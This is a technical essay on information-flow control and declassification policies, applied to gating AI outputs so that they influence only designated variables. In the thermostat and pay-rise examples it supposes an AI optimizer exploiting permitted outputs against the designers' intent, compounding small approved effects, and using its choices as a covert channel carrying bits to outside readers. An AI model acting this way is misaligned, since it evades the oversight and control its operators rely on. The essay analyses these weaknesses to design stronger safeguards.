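# Declassification policies as limits on what an AI output may influence

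## Information flow, release policies and AI outputs

Information-flow control is the part of computer security that deals with where information goes once a program has it. Access control, a more familiar protection, determines which users and programs may open a file. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) surveys three decades of information-flow research, starting from the observation that access control does not limit what a program does with a file after reading it. Most of that research aimed to protect secrets, such as military, medical and financial records. The same theory can also specify which outside sources may influence a value that people rely on. An engineer who lets an AI system set a temperature or approve a refund has this second concern, and wants a guarantee that the output affects only that temperature or refund.

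### Noninterference

The basic property in the field is noninterference. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, explains that one part of a system, or domain, does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence the outputs the second later sees.

The formal definition compares two runs of the same program. Suppose that some of the program's variables are secret ("high") and the others public ("low"), and let a state be an assignment of a value to every variable. Write s =_L t when the states s and t agree on all the public variables, and write C(s) ≈_L C(t) when an observer who sees only public variables cannot tell the run of program C from s apart from its run from t. Then C satisfies noninterference when

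```
for all states s and t:   if s =_L t   then   C(s) ≈_L C(t)
```

Two runs of a program that start with the same public values must look the same to the observer, whatever the secret values are. The program below, based on an example in Sabelfeld and Myers, fails this test. The variable h is secret and l is public.

```
h := h mod 2
l := 0
if h = 1 then l := 1
```

Suppose the program runs once with h = 6 and once with h = 7, starting with l = 0 both times. The first run ends with l = 0 and the second with l = 1, so the observer learns whether h was even or odd. No line copies h into l. The information escapes through the branch, which is why researchers call this an implicit flow. It escapes even when the program skips the assignment in the last line, because ending with l = 0 shows that h was even. A monitor that checked a single run for suspicious assignments to l would detect nothing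 in that case.

Noninterference is a property of the whole set of runs that a program could produce, so nobody can establish it by inspecting one run. It also depends on what the observer can see. Sabelfeld and Myers list several channels that a program's variables leave out, including its running time, whether it halts and how much power it draws. A smart card, for example, draws its power from the terminal it is inserted into. If the terminal is hostile, a program that satisfies noninterference for every variable may still leak its secret through its power consumption. Every noninterference theorem therefore relies on a model of the observer, and it does not rule out leaks through channels that the model omits.

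### Confidentiality and integrity

So far the property protects confidentiality, which keeps information from flowing to the wrong destinations. Integrity keeps the wrong sources from influencing a value. Sabelfeld and Myers credit Kenneth Biba with first observing that the two are duals. The same formula expresses integrity with a new subscript, where s =_T t means that states s and t agree on every trusted variable and may differ in the untrusted ones.

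```
for all states s and t:   if s =_T t   then   C(s) ≈_T C(t)
```

This version requires the trusted variables to end with the same values whatever a stranger writes into the untrusted ones. The three-line program violates it too if h holds the stranger's input and l is a trusted setting, because the stranger can switch l between 0 and 1 even though no line copies h into l.

A value's secrecy is independent of its trustworthiness, so information-flow systems give each value a label that records both levels. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) uses the four combinations of secret or public and trusted or untrusted. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic) describes the same four by what an attacker can do to the data.

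| Label | Can the attacker read it? | Can the attacker change it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, trusted | Yes | No | A railway's published timetable |
| Secret, trusted | No | No | A company's payroll |
| Public, untrusted | Yes | Yes | A comment on an open web page |
| Secret, untrusted | No | Yes | A file that an intruder can overwrite but not open |

Data may move freely towards more secrecy and towards less trust. The timetable may go into the payroll file, and the payroll may feed a calculation that nobody relies on. The formulas forbid movement the other way. Labels also combine, so the sum of a secret number and a public one is secret, and the sum of a trusted number and an untrusted one is untrusted. In systems that compute labels while the program runs, this makes labels more and more restrictive, an effect known as label creep, and results end up too restricted for their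 intended use. Integrity labels have the same problem. A program that mixes a little untrusted text into its calculations early on may have few trusted values left by the end.

Sabelfeld and Myers also note a limit to the duality. A program can ruin the integrity of its data without any outsider's involvement, by computing the wrong answer. Noninterference for integrity rules out an outsider's influence on a value, but it does not guarantee that the value is correct. That requires proving the program correct, which is usually far harder.

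### Declassification and endorsement

Sabelfeld and Sands (2009) observe in *Declassification* that computing systems often release sensitive information deliberately. Their standard examples are a program that publishes the average of a secret list of salaries, a seller who reveals information once the buyer has paid, and a password checker that rejects a wrong guess, which tells the guesser one thing that the password is not. All three are useful, but they violate noninterference because a different secret could have led to a different public output.

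Such a deliberate exception is called declassification. The program lowers a value's confidentiality so that a less trusted party may see it. In the small programming language of Myers and colleagues, the declassify operation returns the value unchanged and alters only its label. The operation itself offers no protection, so safety depends entirely on the rules about what a programmer may declassify and under what conditions.

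Endorsement, the integrity counterpart of declassification, raises a value's integrity so that trusted code may act on it. An online shop endorses the address a customer typed whenever it sends a parcel there. Cecchetti, in a dissertation on integrity in systems whose participants do not trust one another, notes that traditional information-flow systems give strong integrity guarantees only when nothing is endorsed. Real systems need endorsement, but unrestricted use lets attackers compromise them.

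A release policy is a rule that says which exceptions to noninterference a system allows. Sabelfeld and Sands found a large and disconnected literature of such rules and sorted it by four questions:

- What: which part of the secret, or how much of it, may come out?
- Who: who controls the release?
- Where: through which points in the program, or which security levels, must the information pass?
- When: after what event, or after how long, may the release happen?

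Robust declassification limits who can control the release of information. It requires that an attacker who tampers with a program learn no more than one who only watches it. Qualified robustness relaxes this requirement for values that the program has explicitly endorsed.

A policy that limits what information is released can leave other questions open, such as who controls the release. Sabelfeld and Sands show this with a shop whose policy lets it release at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase, for its logs. An attacker who can choose the digits can ask for a different four each time and learn all sixteen in four purchases, even though every release complies with the policy. Sabelfeld and Sands call this laundering, which means using a mechanism built for another purpose to extract a value that was not meant to be released.

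One of the proposed sanity checks for declassification policies, conservativity, requires that a program with no declassification count as secure exactly when it satisfies noninterference. A release policy can then be treated as a list of exceptions to noninterference, and one can reason about those exceptions knowing that the rest of the guarantee holds.

Their article is mostly about secrets, but near the end they remark that the same four questions apply to endorsement. A policy can specify what part of an untrusted value to endorse. It can specify when, as in their example of a program that trusts data only after verifying a digital signature. It can specify where, by requiring untrusted data to follow a particular path before trusted code may use it. For "who", they suggest robust endorsement, under which untrusted data must not influence the decision to endorse.

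This last suggestion deliberately departs from strict duality. Robust declassification keeps untrusted data away from the decision to release a secret. Its exact dual would keep secret data away from the decision to endorse, which is a different protection. Sabelfeld and Sands reason that because both operations are privileged and dangerous, it might make sense to put similar constraints on them rather than dual ones. They propose this as a direction for research and prove nothing about it.

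### Guaranteed-safe AI

Some AI researchers have arrived at a similar architecture through safety engineering. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in a safety-critical AI system, because testers may miss failures that an adversary later finds. They propose a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the AI system meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to.

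One of their examples is screening DNA and other sequences before a laboratory synthesizes them. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease, and the specification requires rejecting any sequence that could help make a pathogen or toxin. For each sequence, the AI system must show that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound. In the general scheme, the verifier must approve every output before it reaches the world, regardless of how developers made the AI system or whether anyone can interpret its workings.

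The guarantee is relative to the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how much errors in the model could weaken it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.001 and n is 100, that is about 90 per cent. The calculation takes the error rate as given. A system that searches through many outputs for the highest-scoring one may find the model's mistakes more often than chance, because outputs that the model wrongly rates as harmless may also score well.

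Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications that are hyperproperties, meaning properties of sets of runs rather than of single runs. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, so an engineer could make it the safety specification and have the verifier prove that an AI system's output influences nothing anyone relies on.

Such a proof would make the system useless. If the AI output takes the place of the untrusted input in the integrity formula, the formula requires every trusted variable to end up with the same value whatever the output is. The operator could then replace the output with a blank page without changing anything that anyone relies on. Among the conservative specifications that Dalrymple and colleagues mention is a requirement that the AI have no incentive to influence any part of the external world, and they concede that approaches of this sort bring difficulties of their own. Anyone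 who wants the system to be useful has to allow it some influence and specify how much and on what.

### The AI output as untrusted data

In information-flow terms, an AI output is untrusted data, and the designated variable, which the output may affect, is trusted. Permitting the output to influence that variable is an endorsement, and the trusted code that performs the endorsement is the gate. Which variables an output may affect is a question of integrity, but declassification also applies when the output might reveal the system's secrets to outsiders.

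"Untrusted" here describes where a value came from, not the quality of the model. A language model's output depends on its training data, its instructions and whatever text it has just read, and nobody can vouch for all of these. Myers and colleagues assume that the attacker controls all low-integrity data. Applying the same assumption to AI outputs is pessimistic and will sometimes forbid harmless things, but it gives one guarantee that holds whether the model makes mistakes, has been manipulated by a stranger or is pursuing an objective of its own.

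In a constructed example, a model proposes an office temperature once an hour. The gate accepts 18, 19, 20 or 21 degrees and otherwise leaves the thermostat unchanged. The thermostat setting is the designated variable. The policy specifies what may pass (one of four numbers), where (at the gate) and when (hourly). As for who, the model chooses the number but cannot influence whether the gate runs or which numbers it accepts.

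Strict noninterference fails for the thermostat, as it should, but it also fails for the gas bill, which is not a designated variable but depends on the thermostat. Requiring every trusted variable except the thermostat to stay the same would therefore be too strict. The workable requirement is that any two outputs that lead the gate to the same setting leave every other trusted variable the same. All of the model's influence then runs through the setting, so whoever writes the policy must consider what the setting affects.

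This guarantee holds for every output, however the model arrived at it. The thermostat stays between 18 and 21 degrees whether the number came from a careful forecast or a stranger's e-mail. But whoever chose the range probably expected the model to vary the temperature within it for the comfort of the staff. An optimizer, which searches the available outputs for the one that scores best on its objective, may well propose 18 every hour all winter if it is scored on the gas bill, and the policy allows every one of those proposals. The hourly choice among four numbers can also carry two bits, or 48 bits a day, to anyone who can read the thermostat.

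Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the general form of this problem as Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop tracking it once a system optimizes against it, so a strong optimizer may need a very accurate specification. They also ask for specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that the pressure to optimize ends. A gate meets this second condition, since a proposal of 20 degrees passes and no proposal can do better than pass. The system can still optimize its choice among the outputs that pass, which the policy does not restrict. Does a release policy still guarantee anything when the sender picks the best of the permitted outputs?

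## Releasing an average salary: rules on what may pass

A company employs five people on salaries of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand a year. It keeps the salaries secret but publishes their average, 50 thousand. A program that publishes this average violates noninterference, so the company needs a weaker guarantee that lets the program release only the average and nothing else about the payroll. Such a rule specifies what may be released, which is the "what" question Sabelfeld and Sands ask of a release policy. Engineers can use the same kind of rule to limit how much of an AI output reaches a designated variable.

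### Sorting secrets into classes

In a simpler case, the secret is a whole number and a program may reveal only whether it is even or odd. Sabelfeld and Sands state this rule precisely, as a relation between possible values of the secret.

```
m Parity n   if and only if   m mod 2 = n mod 2
```

The numbers 6 and 8 stand in this relation, while 6 and 7 do not. The relation sorts the whole numbers into two classes, and an observer who knows only the parity cannot tell two members of a class apart. Let s(m) be what the observer sees when the secret is m. The program reveals at most the parity if

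```
for all m and n:   if m Parity n   then   s(m) = s(n)
```

The formula assumes the observer already knows the parity and requires that the program reveal nothing more. Noninterference is the special case in which all numbers belong to one class, so every secret must produce the same output. If every number has its own class, the formula holds for any program and protects nothing. The approach goes back to work by E. S. Cohen in the 1970s.

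Two company payrolls belong to the same class when their averages are equal, so the real payroll is in the same class as one in which everybody earns 50. If salaries are whole thousands, 169,362,501 different payrolls average 50, and a program that releases only the average must look the same to the observer on all of them. This guarantee about the program doesn't account for what people know from elsewhere. If the four lowest-paid employees pool their figures, they can subtract their total of 180 from the full payroll of 250 and find that the fifth person earns 70.

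Classes also restrict which information a program may release, not just how much. *Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security* (Balliu, Dam and Le Guernic, 2011) restates release policies in a logic of what an observer knows. One of its example programs outputs 1 if a secret number is zero and 2 if it is not. The program is secure under a policy that releases whether the number is zero. It is insecure under a policy that releases whether the number is at least zero, because 0 and 1 then share a class and the output tells them apart. Both policies allow one bit and the program releases one bit, so a limit on quantity alone would not detect the violation.

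### Delimited release

In *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, Sabelfeld and Myers take the classes from the program text. The programmer uses a declassify operation to mark each expression whose value may be released. Sabelfeld and Myers call these expressions escape hatches, and together they form the policy. The salary program, in which h1 to h5 are the secret salaries and avg is public, has one escape hatch.

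```
avg := declassify((h1 + h2 + h3 + h4 + h5) / 5)
```

A program C satisfies delimited release when

```
for all states s and t:
   if s =_L t  and  e(s) = e(t) for every escape hatch e
   then C(s) ≈_L C(t)
```

Here e(s) is the value of the expression e in the starting state s. If two starting states agree on the public variables and on every declared expression, the observer must see the same results from both. A program without escape hatches has no declared expressions to compare, so the formula reduces to noninterference.

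The salary program passes this test. The following program contains exactly the same declassify line and does not pass.

```
h2 := h1;  h3 := h1;  h4 := h1;  h5 := h1
avg := declassify((h1 + h2 + h3 + h4 + h5) / 5)
```

The attack copies the first salary into all five slots and then publishes the average, which is 30. Delimited release forbids this because payrolls with the same original average must produce the same output. If the first two people swapped salaries, the original average would still be 50, but the program would publish 40. The definition evaluates the escape hatch on the original salaries, whereas the program evaluates it on the overwritten ones.

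Sabelfeld and Myers enforce the property with a type system, a set of rules that a compiler can check before the program runs. The main rule is that a program may not change a variable before a declassification that uses it. They prove that every program that obeys the rules satisfies delimited release. Some harmless programs also break the rules, such as one that replaces a secret number with its parity and then declassifies the result, which reveals less than the policy allows.

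In another of their examples, an electronic wallet holds a secret sum. A shop's program may test whether the wallet covers a price and, if it does, move that amount from the wallet to a public total of money spent. Each purchase reveals the result of one comparison. An attacker can put the test in a loop and set the price to 8, then 4, then 2, then 1. If the wallet holds 13, the purchase at 8 succeeds and leaves 5, the one at 4 succeeds and leaves 1, the one at 2 fails, and the one at 1 succeeds. The public total is now 13, the secret amount. Delimited release rejects the loop because the policy permits one comparison, with the price as it stood at the start. If that price was 5, wallets of 12 and 13 both cover it, but the loop ends with different totals.

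### Repeated releases

The wallet loop sits inside a single program, so the definition can cover all its steps together. Releases that an organisation approves separately are harder to control. Suppose the company publishes the average of all five salaries, which is 50. A month later, a report on long-serving staff gives the average without the last person, which is 45. The totals are 250 and 180, so the last person's salary is 70.

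An outsider could not work out anyone's salary from either average alone. But each average sorts the payrolls into classes differently, so an observer who has both can rule out every payroll that doesn't match both. Of the 169 million payrolls that average 50, about a million also average 45 without the last person, and the last person earns 70 in all of them.

A program that declares both averages as escape hatches satisfies delimited release. So does a program that declares both and then publishes the last salary, 70, outright, because two payrolls that agree on both averages must also agree on that salary. The definition correctly treats the two permissions together as releasing the salary, but someone who grants them one at a time may not notice that they do. Balliu and colleagues compare the observer's knowledge after each output with a limit that the policy fixes in advance. If the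 policy permits only the five-person average, the first figure takes the observer up to the limit and the second goes past it. This check works when one policy covers the whole sequence of outputs, but if each query has its own policy, both queries pass.

The shop that gives away a whole card number four digits at a time makes the same mistake, because its rule doesn't specify which four digits it may log. Specifying them fixes the problem. *Practical Information-flow Control in Web-based Information Systems*, by Li and Zdancewic, describes a scripting language for websites in which a policy attached to the data can, for instance, allow only the last four digits to appear on a page. Two card numbers are then in the same class when their last four digits agree. Each class contains a trillion numbers, however many purchases the customer makes.

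### What delimited release fails to catch

Delimited release accepts some leaks that a programmer would want to stop, even within one program. Sabelfeld and Sands give an example in which h is secret and l is public.

```
if true then l := h * h
else l := declassify(h * h)
```

The condition is always true, so the program never reaches the declassify operation and writes the square of the secret into a public variable without declassifying it. But delimited release collects escape hatches from the whole program text, including lines that can never run, so the square counts as declared. Any two secrets with the same square, such as 3 and −3, produce the same result, so the program satisfies delimited release despite the leak.

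Sabelfeld and Sands call this occlusion, and they propose the general principle that a declassification should never mask another leak. Most policies on what may be released satisfy this principle, but delimited release does not. If a forgotten debugging branch in the payroll program declassified h1, delimited release would also accept a working line that publishes the first salary. Sabelfeld and Myers acknowledge a similar limitation. If a program declassifies one secret or another depending on a public switch, the definition counts both as released, and it cannot express the rule that either may be released but not both.

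Delimited release also has a weakness with one-to-one functions, which give a different result for every input. An escape hatch affects the definition only through the secrets it maps to the same result, and here there are none. A program may therefore declassify f(h) for a one-to-one f, then copy h itself into a public variable, and still satisfy delimited release. If each bonus is exactly a tenth of the salary, a company that publishes every bonus has clearly released the salaries. The problem is easier to miss with encryption. Encryption under a fixed key has to be one-to-one, or nobody could decrypt the result, so a policy that permits releasing the encrypted text also permits releasing the plain text, however hard it is to recover one from the other.

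Hash functions, which condense an input into a short code, can give two inputs the same code, but this protects a secret input only a little. Delimited release accepts a program, described by Sabelfeld and Sands, that declassifies the hash of a password, tests whether any other input has the same hash and, if none does, publishes the password.

### Relaxed noninterference

In *Downgrading Policies and Relaxed Noninterference*, Li and Zdancewic (2005) try to control which computations may release a secret. They attach to each secret a set of functions, written in a small programming language, that describe the permitted ways of making it public. A function that always returns the same constant keeps the secret completely hidden, while the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, makes it public. Useful policies lie between these extremes.

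One policy allows a program to release information about a secret only by comparing the lowest 64 bits of the secret's hash with a public value. A program that follows this policy calculates the hash, cuts it to 64 bits and makes the comparison. At each step, the label on the intermediate result records what remains to be done before it becomes public. If the program instead divides the hash by 3 and takes the remainder, the result stays secret.

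The average salary needs an extension of the scheme, because Li and Zdancewic's basic policies let a secret combine only with constants and public values. In the extended version a policy may mention other secrets. The first salary would carry the policy

```
x  →  (x + h2 + h3 + h4 + h5) / 5
```

and each of the other salaries would carry a matching one.

For the basic policies, Li and Zdancewic prove that every program that passes their type checker and returns a public result is equivalent to one of the form

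```
f( n1(h1), n2(h2), ..., nk(hk) )
```

where f contains no secrets and each n is a function that the policy permits for that secret. Apart from what an observer might infer from whether the program halts, everything secret in the result has come through a permitted function. They call this guarantee relaxed noninterference. Ngo, Naumann and Rezk (2020), in *Type-based Declassification for Free (with appendix)*, show that an ordinary type checker can enforce policies of this sort. The program receives the secret as a value of an opaque type, which it can store and pass around but cannot inspect, along with a release function that accepts values of that type.

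For a password, the natural policy is a function that takes the password and a public guess and returns whether they are equal. Li and Zdancewic point out that this policy still permits a program that reveals the whole password by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until the test succeeds. In terms of classes, the equality test is equivalent to full release, because for any two different passwords there is a guess that separates them. But trying every value of a 64-bit secret at a billion guesses a second would take about 585 years, whereas the identity function releases the secret in one step.

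Relaxed noninterference does treat the two policies as different, because it compares functions using a fixed set of rewriting rules, and those rules never turn an equality test into the identity function. Sabelfeld and Sands doubt that this is a clear guarantee. To ensure that an attacker can extract a secret no faster than by using the permitted functions as written, the rules would have to preserve running time, and Li and Zdancewic's rules do not always do so. Even slow extraction offers little protection when there are few possible secrets. If every salary is a whole number of thousands up to 200, someone who may test guesses against the first salary needs at most 200 guesses.

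### The same rule for influence

Sabelfeld and Sands expect rules about what may pass to carry over to endorsement with essentially the same mathematics. Integrity policies of this kind in Li and Zdancewic's language for websites require trustworthy data to result from an expected computation or match an expected pattern. Developers of language-model agents apply a similar idea when they restrict an output to a fixed type, such as yes or no.

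Suppose, as a constructed example, that the company asks a language model to read each employee's appraisal and propose a pay rise. The percentage rise is the designated variable. The gate applies a function f, which maps the outputs "0", "2", "4" and "6" to those percentages and maps any other text to 0. Let D(a, s) be the rise that results when the model's output is a and the trusted variables start in state s. The rule for influence is

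```
for all outputs a and b, and all trusted states s:
   if f(a) = f(b)   then   D(a, s) = D(b, s)
```

If two AI outputs have the same value of f, the designated variable must have the same value under both. This rule adapts the formula for delimited release by replacing the secret with the AI output, the escape hatch with f, and what the observer sees with the designated variable.

The rule guarantees that two texts can have different effects only if f maps them to different values. A three-page plea for a rise of 10 per cent has the same effect as an empty reply, since f maps both to 0. An optimizer that searches a billion texts can get only the rises it could get by trying the four accepted texts.

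How strict the formula is depends on f. If f is constant, the formula is noninterference and the model has no effect on the rise. If f is the identity function, any difference between two outputs may change the rise and the formula forbids nothing. The same is true of any one-to-one f, so a gate that only reformats the text reversibly is no stricter than one that passes it unchanged.

The formula compares the effects of outputs only with one another, not with a correct answer, so it does not determine which setting the gate should choose. A faulty gate that multiplies every rise by ten satisfies the formula, because equal proposals still lead to equal rises. To exclude such a gate, the engineer must separately require that D(a, s) equal f(a). This requirement is what caps the rise at 6 per cent. Li, Mao and Zdancewic argue more generally in *Information Integrity Policies* that integrity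 based on information flow is weaker than practice needs.

Even with a correct gate, the model can choose freely among the four rises, as the office model could among its four temperatures. Small permitted effects can also add up, as the digits of the card number did. Suppose that the model may make a proposal every month and that each approved rise applies to the current salary. Twelve rises of 6 per cent, each within the cap, would take the person on 30 to just over 60 by the end of the year. The company can prevent this by applying the cap to the whole year, so that no salary may end December more than 6 per cent above its January level.

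## An encryption device and a paid-for key: rules on where and when

A rule on what information may pass ignores the path it takes. Delimited release, for instance, accepted a program that published the square of a secret without reaching its declassify operation. Sometimes the path is the engineer's main concern. An engineer might build a device that sits between an office full of secret messages and a public network. A unit inside the device encrypts each message from the office and sends out the result. The engineer wants nothing from the office to reach the network by any other path, such as an unencrypted packet header.

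### Intransitive noninterference

Ordinary noninterference cannot express this policy because it arranges security levels in an order, which makes permissions transitive. If the office may send to the encryptor and the encryptor may send to the network, then the office may also send directly to the network. Intransitive noninterference removes this transitivity, so the policy can list the permitted direct flows.

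| From | To | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Encryptor | Yes |
| Encryptor | Network | Yes |
| Office | Network | No |

*Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) defines the property for sequences of actions, each of which belongs to one domain of the system. An observer must see the same thing if all actions that had no permitted path to that observer are deleted ("purged") from the sequence.

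```
for all action sequences α and all domains d:
   view_d( run(α) ) = view_d( run( purge(α, d) ) )
```

The purge for the network works backwards from the end of a sequence, using a list of domains that at first contains only the network. It keeps an action if the action's domain may send directly to a domain on the list, and adds the action's domain to the list. It deletes every other action.

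Suppose the office loads message A, the encryptor encrypts and sends it, and the office then loads message B. The loading of B is deleted because the office may not send to the network. The encryptor may, so its action is kept and the encryptor joins the list. The loading of A is then kept because the office may send to the encryptor. The network must therefore look the same whether or not the office ever loaded B, so a device that put the length of each new message into a packet header would fail. Ordinary noninterference, with the office barred from the network, would also delete the loading of A, so any device whose output depended on A would fail.

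The definition does not restrict what the encryptor sends. A faulty unit that sends message A in plain text passes the same test, because A took the permitted path. A laundering attack that feeds the unit a secret the engineer never meant it to handle also passes.

Nontransitive noninterference has a similar name but is stricter about the same list of flows. *Verifying Type Soundness for Nontransitive Information Flow Security* (Zhang, 2026) describes code downloaded from the internet, a privileged service and a protected library. The downloaded code may call the service and the service may call the library, but the downloaded code may not influence the library, even through the service. It may ask the service to add a line to a log that an administrator reads, but not to print the code's own data, because printing runs library code on that data.

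Formally, the final value of a variable at a given level may depend only on the starting values at that level and at levels with direct permission to influence it. The encryption device breaks this rule by design, since its network traffic depends on the office. An engineer who lists direct flows must therefore decide whether the component in the middle is a checkpoint, which makes indirect flow acceptable, or a go-between that an outsider could exploit.

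### Marked points in the code

Intransitive noninterference restricts which security levels information may flow between, a restriction Sabelfeld and Sands call level locality. Code locality restricts release to marked commands in the program. The encryptor might run a thousand lines of code, and level locality alone would let any of them send data to the network. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a definition by Mantel and Sands that combines the two, allowing an exceptional flow between levels only at a marked command.

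Marks alone don't settle what counts as a leak. In the program below, h, h1 and h2 are secret and l is public.

```
if h = 0 then l := declassify(h1)
else l := declassify(h2)
```

Both assignments are marked, but an observer who can tell which one ran also learns whether h is zero. Mantel and Sands reject the program unless it first releases the result of the test, while a definition by Dam accepts it unchanged.

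Askarov and Sabelfeld (2007), in *Gradual Release*, express code locality in terms of what an observer knows. They represent that knowledge as the set of starting values that fit everything the observer has seen so far. The set can only shrink as the program produces more output. Gradual release requires that it shrink only at release events, which are the moments when a marked declassification runs. If K_i is the set after the i-th visible event, then

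```
for every visible event i that is not a release event:   K_i = K_(i-1)
```

Suppose a shop sells software that a four-digit key unlocks. At first the customer cannot exclude any of the 10,000 possible keys. A page that asks for payment leaves all 10,000 possible, because the shop would display it whatever the key was. Releasing the key leaves only one. If the payment page also displayed the key's last digit, only 1,000 keys would remain possible before any release event, and the shop's program would violate gradual release.

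The rule catches a leak that delimited release misses.

```
h1 := h2;  h2 := 0
l1 := declassify(h2)
h2 := h1
l2 := h2
```

The declassify operation publishes a zero, and the last line publishes the original secret. Delimited release accepts the program because h2 is a declared expression. Gradual release rejects it because the observer learns the secret at an unmarked line.

Gradual release does not restrict which value is released. In the type system that Askarov and Sabelfeld use to enforce it, the declassification rule does not depend on the expression being released. A shop's program would still pass the type check if it released the master key instead of the customer's key at the marked command.

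### Release after payment

Gradual release also does not restrict when the marked command may run, so a shop that releases the key before the customer pays still satisfies it. Sabelfeld and Sands distinguish three kinds of rule about time.

A complexity-based rule requires that learning the whole secret take computation that grows faster than any polynomial in the secret's length. The bound describes what happens as keys get longer, so it doesn't determine how many days a particular key will stay secret.

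Under a probabilistic rule, the chance that an observer learns something must stay below a small constant. Sabelfeld and Sands, with some hesitation, class this as a rule about time because it makes leaks infrequent. If a fault in the shop gives each visitor a one-in-a-million chance of seeing the key, each visit may satisfy the rule, but after a million independent visits there is a 63 per cent chance that somebody has seen the key.

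The shop needs a relative rule, which ties release to another event. Here, the program may release the key only after the payment has arrived. Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg add such conditions to gradual release in *Expressive Declassification Policies and Modular Static Enforcement*. In their main example, a clinic gives an insurer a patient's diagnosis but not the doctor's notes. The clinic may release the diagnosis only if the record is the latest version, a doctor has committed it, the audit log already contains an entry for the release, and both the bookkeeper and the insurer's representative have valid credentials. Each condition is a statement about the program's state at the marked command, so a verifier can check that it holds on every path leading there.

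Chong and Myers had earlier attached conditions of this sort to variables. Their property, noninterference "until", requires that the key not affect what the customer sees until the declared conditions hold. Sabelfeld and Sands explain that the property covers only programs that a type checker has already accepted, and that the checker rejects some harmless ones, such as a program that sets a public variable if h > h, which is never true. A generalized form drops the type checker and accepts such programs, but it applies to each run only up to the last declared release.

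This allows what Sabelfeld and Sands call a trailing attack. In their example, a password checker releases the result of a guess, and then a line added by an attacker copies out an unrelated secret. In the shop, the added line might print another customer's card number after the sale. The generalized definition accepts this program because the leak comes after the last release the definition covers. Gradual release detects the leak because the card number narrows the observer's set at an event that is not a release. *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies* (Broberg, van Delft and Sands, 2015) leaves noninterference "until" out of its comparison of definitions because noninterference "until" doesn't specify how a program must treat information once released.

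### The pad and the encrypted message

Whether a release is harmless sometimes depends on an earlier release. A one-time pad is a random string of bits, as long as the message, that the sender uses once. The encrypted message has a 1 wherever the message and the pad differ and a 0 wherever they agree.

```
message      1011
pad          0110
encrypted    1101
```

There are 16 possible messages and 16 possible pads, which makes 256 combinations. An observer who sees only the encrypted text 1101 can narrow these to 16, one for each message, each with a different pad. An observer who sees only the pad is also left with 16, one for each message, so either release alone reveals nothing about the message. An observer who sees both is left with one combination, in which the message is 1011.

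Sabelfeld and Sands mention a policy for this case, under which the program may declassify the pad or the encrypted message only if it has not declassified the other. The policy is relative, since each permission depends on whether another release has occurred. Gradual release cannot enforce this rule because it accepts a program that releases both strings at marked commands, even though the observer learns the whole message at the second release.

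A declassification policy can change while a program runs. Broberg and colleagues consider a program that publishes an encrypted secret while the policy allows both the secret and the key to become public. The policy then withdraws permission for the secret but not for the key, and the program publishes the key. They find it reasonable to accept this, because releasing a key reveals whatever the program has already published encrypted with it. They contrast it with a report that contains the average of Bob's and Carla's salaries. If Carla then withdraws her permission and the report adds Bob's salary, readers can work out hers, so a policy that respected her refusal would forbid adding Bob's salary.

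Both programs combine two releases, and the policy permits each one when it happens. All the definitions that Broberg and colleagues survey treat a policy as a list of permissions, any one of which is enough to allow a release. Anyone who wants to allow either release but never both therefore has to prohibit the combination explicitly.

Even then, the rule tracks release operations rather than the information they reveal. Suppose a program releases the pad and also declassifies the variable for the encrypted message after overwriting that variable with zeros. The second release reveals nothing, but the rule rejects the program because of it. The rule can also make the more dangerous error of permitting an unsafe release. If a backup program has already copied the encrypted message to a public server without a declassify operation, the record of releases is empty and the rule permits the release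 of the pad.

### Errors found in the definitions

In 2026, researchers were still correcting definitions of where and when a program may declassify information. *Compositional security definitions for higher-order where declassification* (Menz, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) examines languages in which programs can pass functions to one another. Earlier definitions for these languages label only memory locations. They treat every value as secure, including a function, because a function does nothing until it is called. A function that copies a secret into a public variable therefore counts as secure, and so does its argument, but calling the function on that argument leaks the secret.

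Developers therefore cannot prove a library secure just once, because everyone who uses it has to check their whole program again. Menz and colleagues instead judge functions by their results. Two functions are indistinguishable to an observer if they give indistinguishable results on indistinguishable inputs, and the comparison stops once a release relevant to that observer has occurred. They prove that, under this definition, secure parts always combine into a secure whole.

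In *Assuming You Knew*, Naumann (2026) corrects a definition that he and a colleague published in 2018. Leaving aside programs that never finish, the definition has the form

```
K_after  ⊇  K_before ∩ R
```

where K_before and K_after are the sets of inputs that the observer considers possible before and after an event, and R is the set of inputs that the release policy leaves open. An event may rule out an input only if the policy also rules it out. The 2018 paper calculated R from the events that an observer could see, and a proof that relied on this was wrong. The corrected version calculates R from the program's full run, including the internal steps at which it reaches a release command.

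Naumann then checked the new version in Rocq, a proof assistant, using an AI coding assistant to write the proofs, and found more mistakes. For example, under the original definition of knowledge, the claim that each new observation can only narrow the observer's set had a counterexample. The result for nontransitive noninterference had rested on a pen-and-paper proof. Zhang's machine-checked proof confirms, for a simpler language, that every program the type system accepts has the property.

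### One gated route to a price

Rules on where and when can also govern an AI output. Suppose a supermarket lets a language model propose the next day's price for a loaf of bread. The price is the designated variable, and the policy lets the model influence it only through a gate. The gate opens only after the tills have closed, so that the price doesn't change while a customer is carrying a loaf to the checkout.

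The purge test for the encryption device applies to the route. If the model sends a proposal after the gate has run for the last time, that proposal must not change the price. Let P_t(a, s) be the price at time t when the model's outputs are a and the trusted variables start in state s. Before closing time, P_t(a, s) must not depend on a.

```
for all outputs a and b, all trusted states s,
and all times t before closing:   P_t(a, s) = P_t(b, s)
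```

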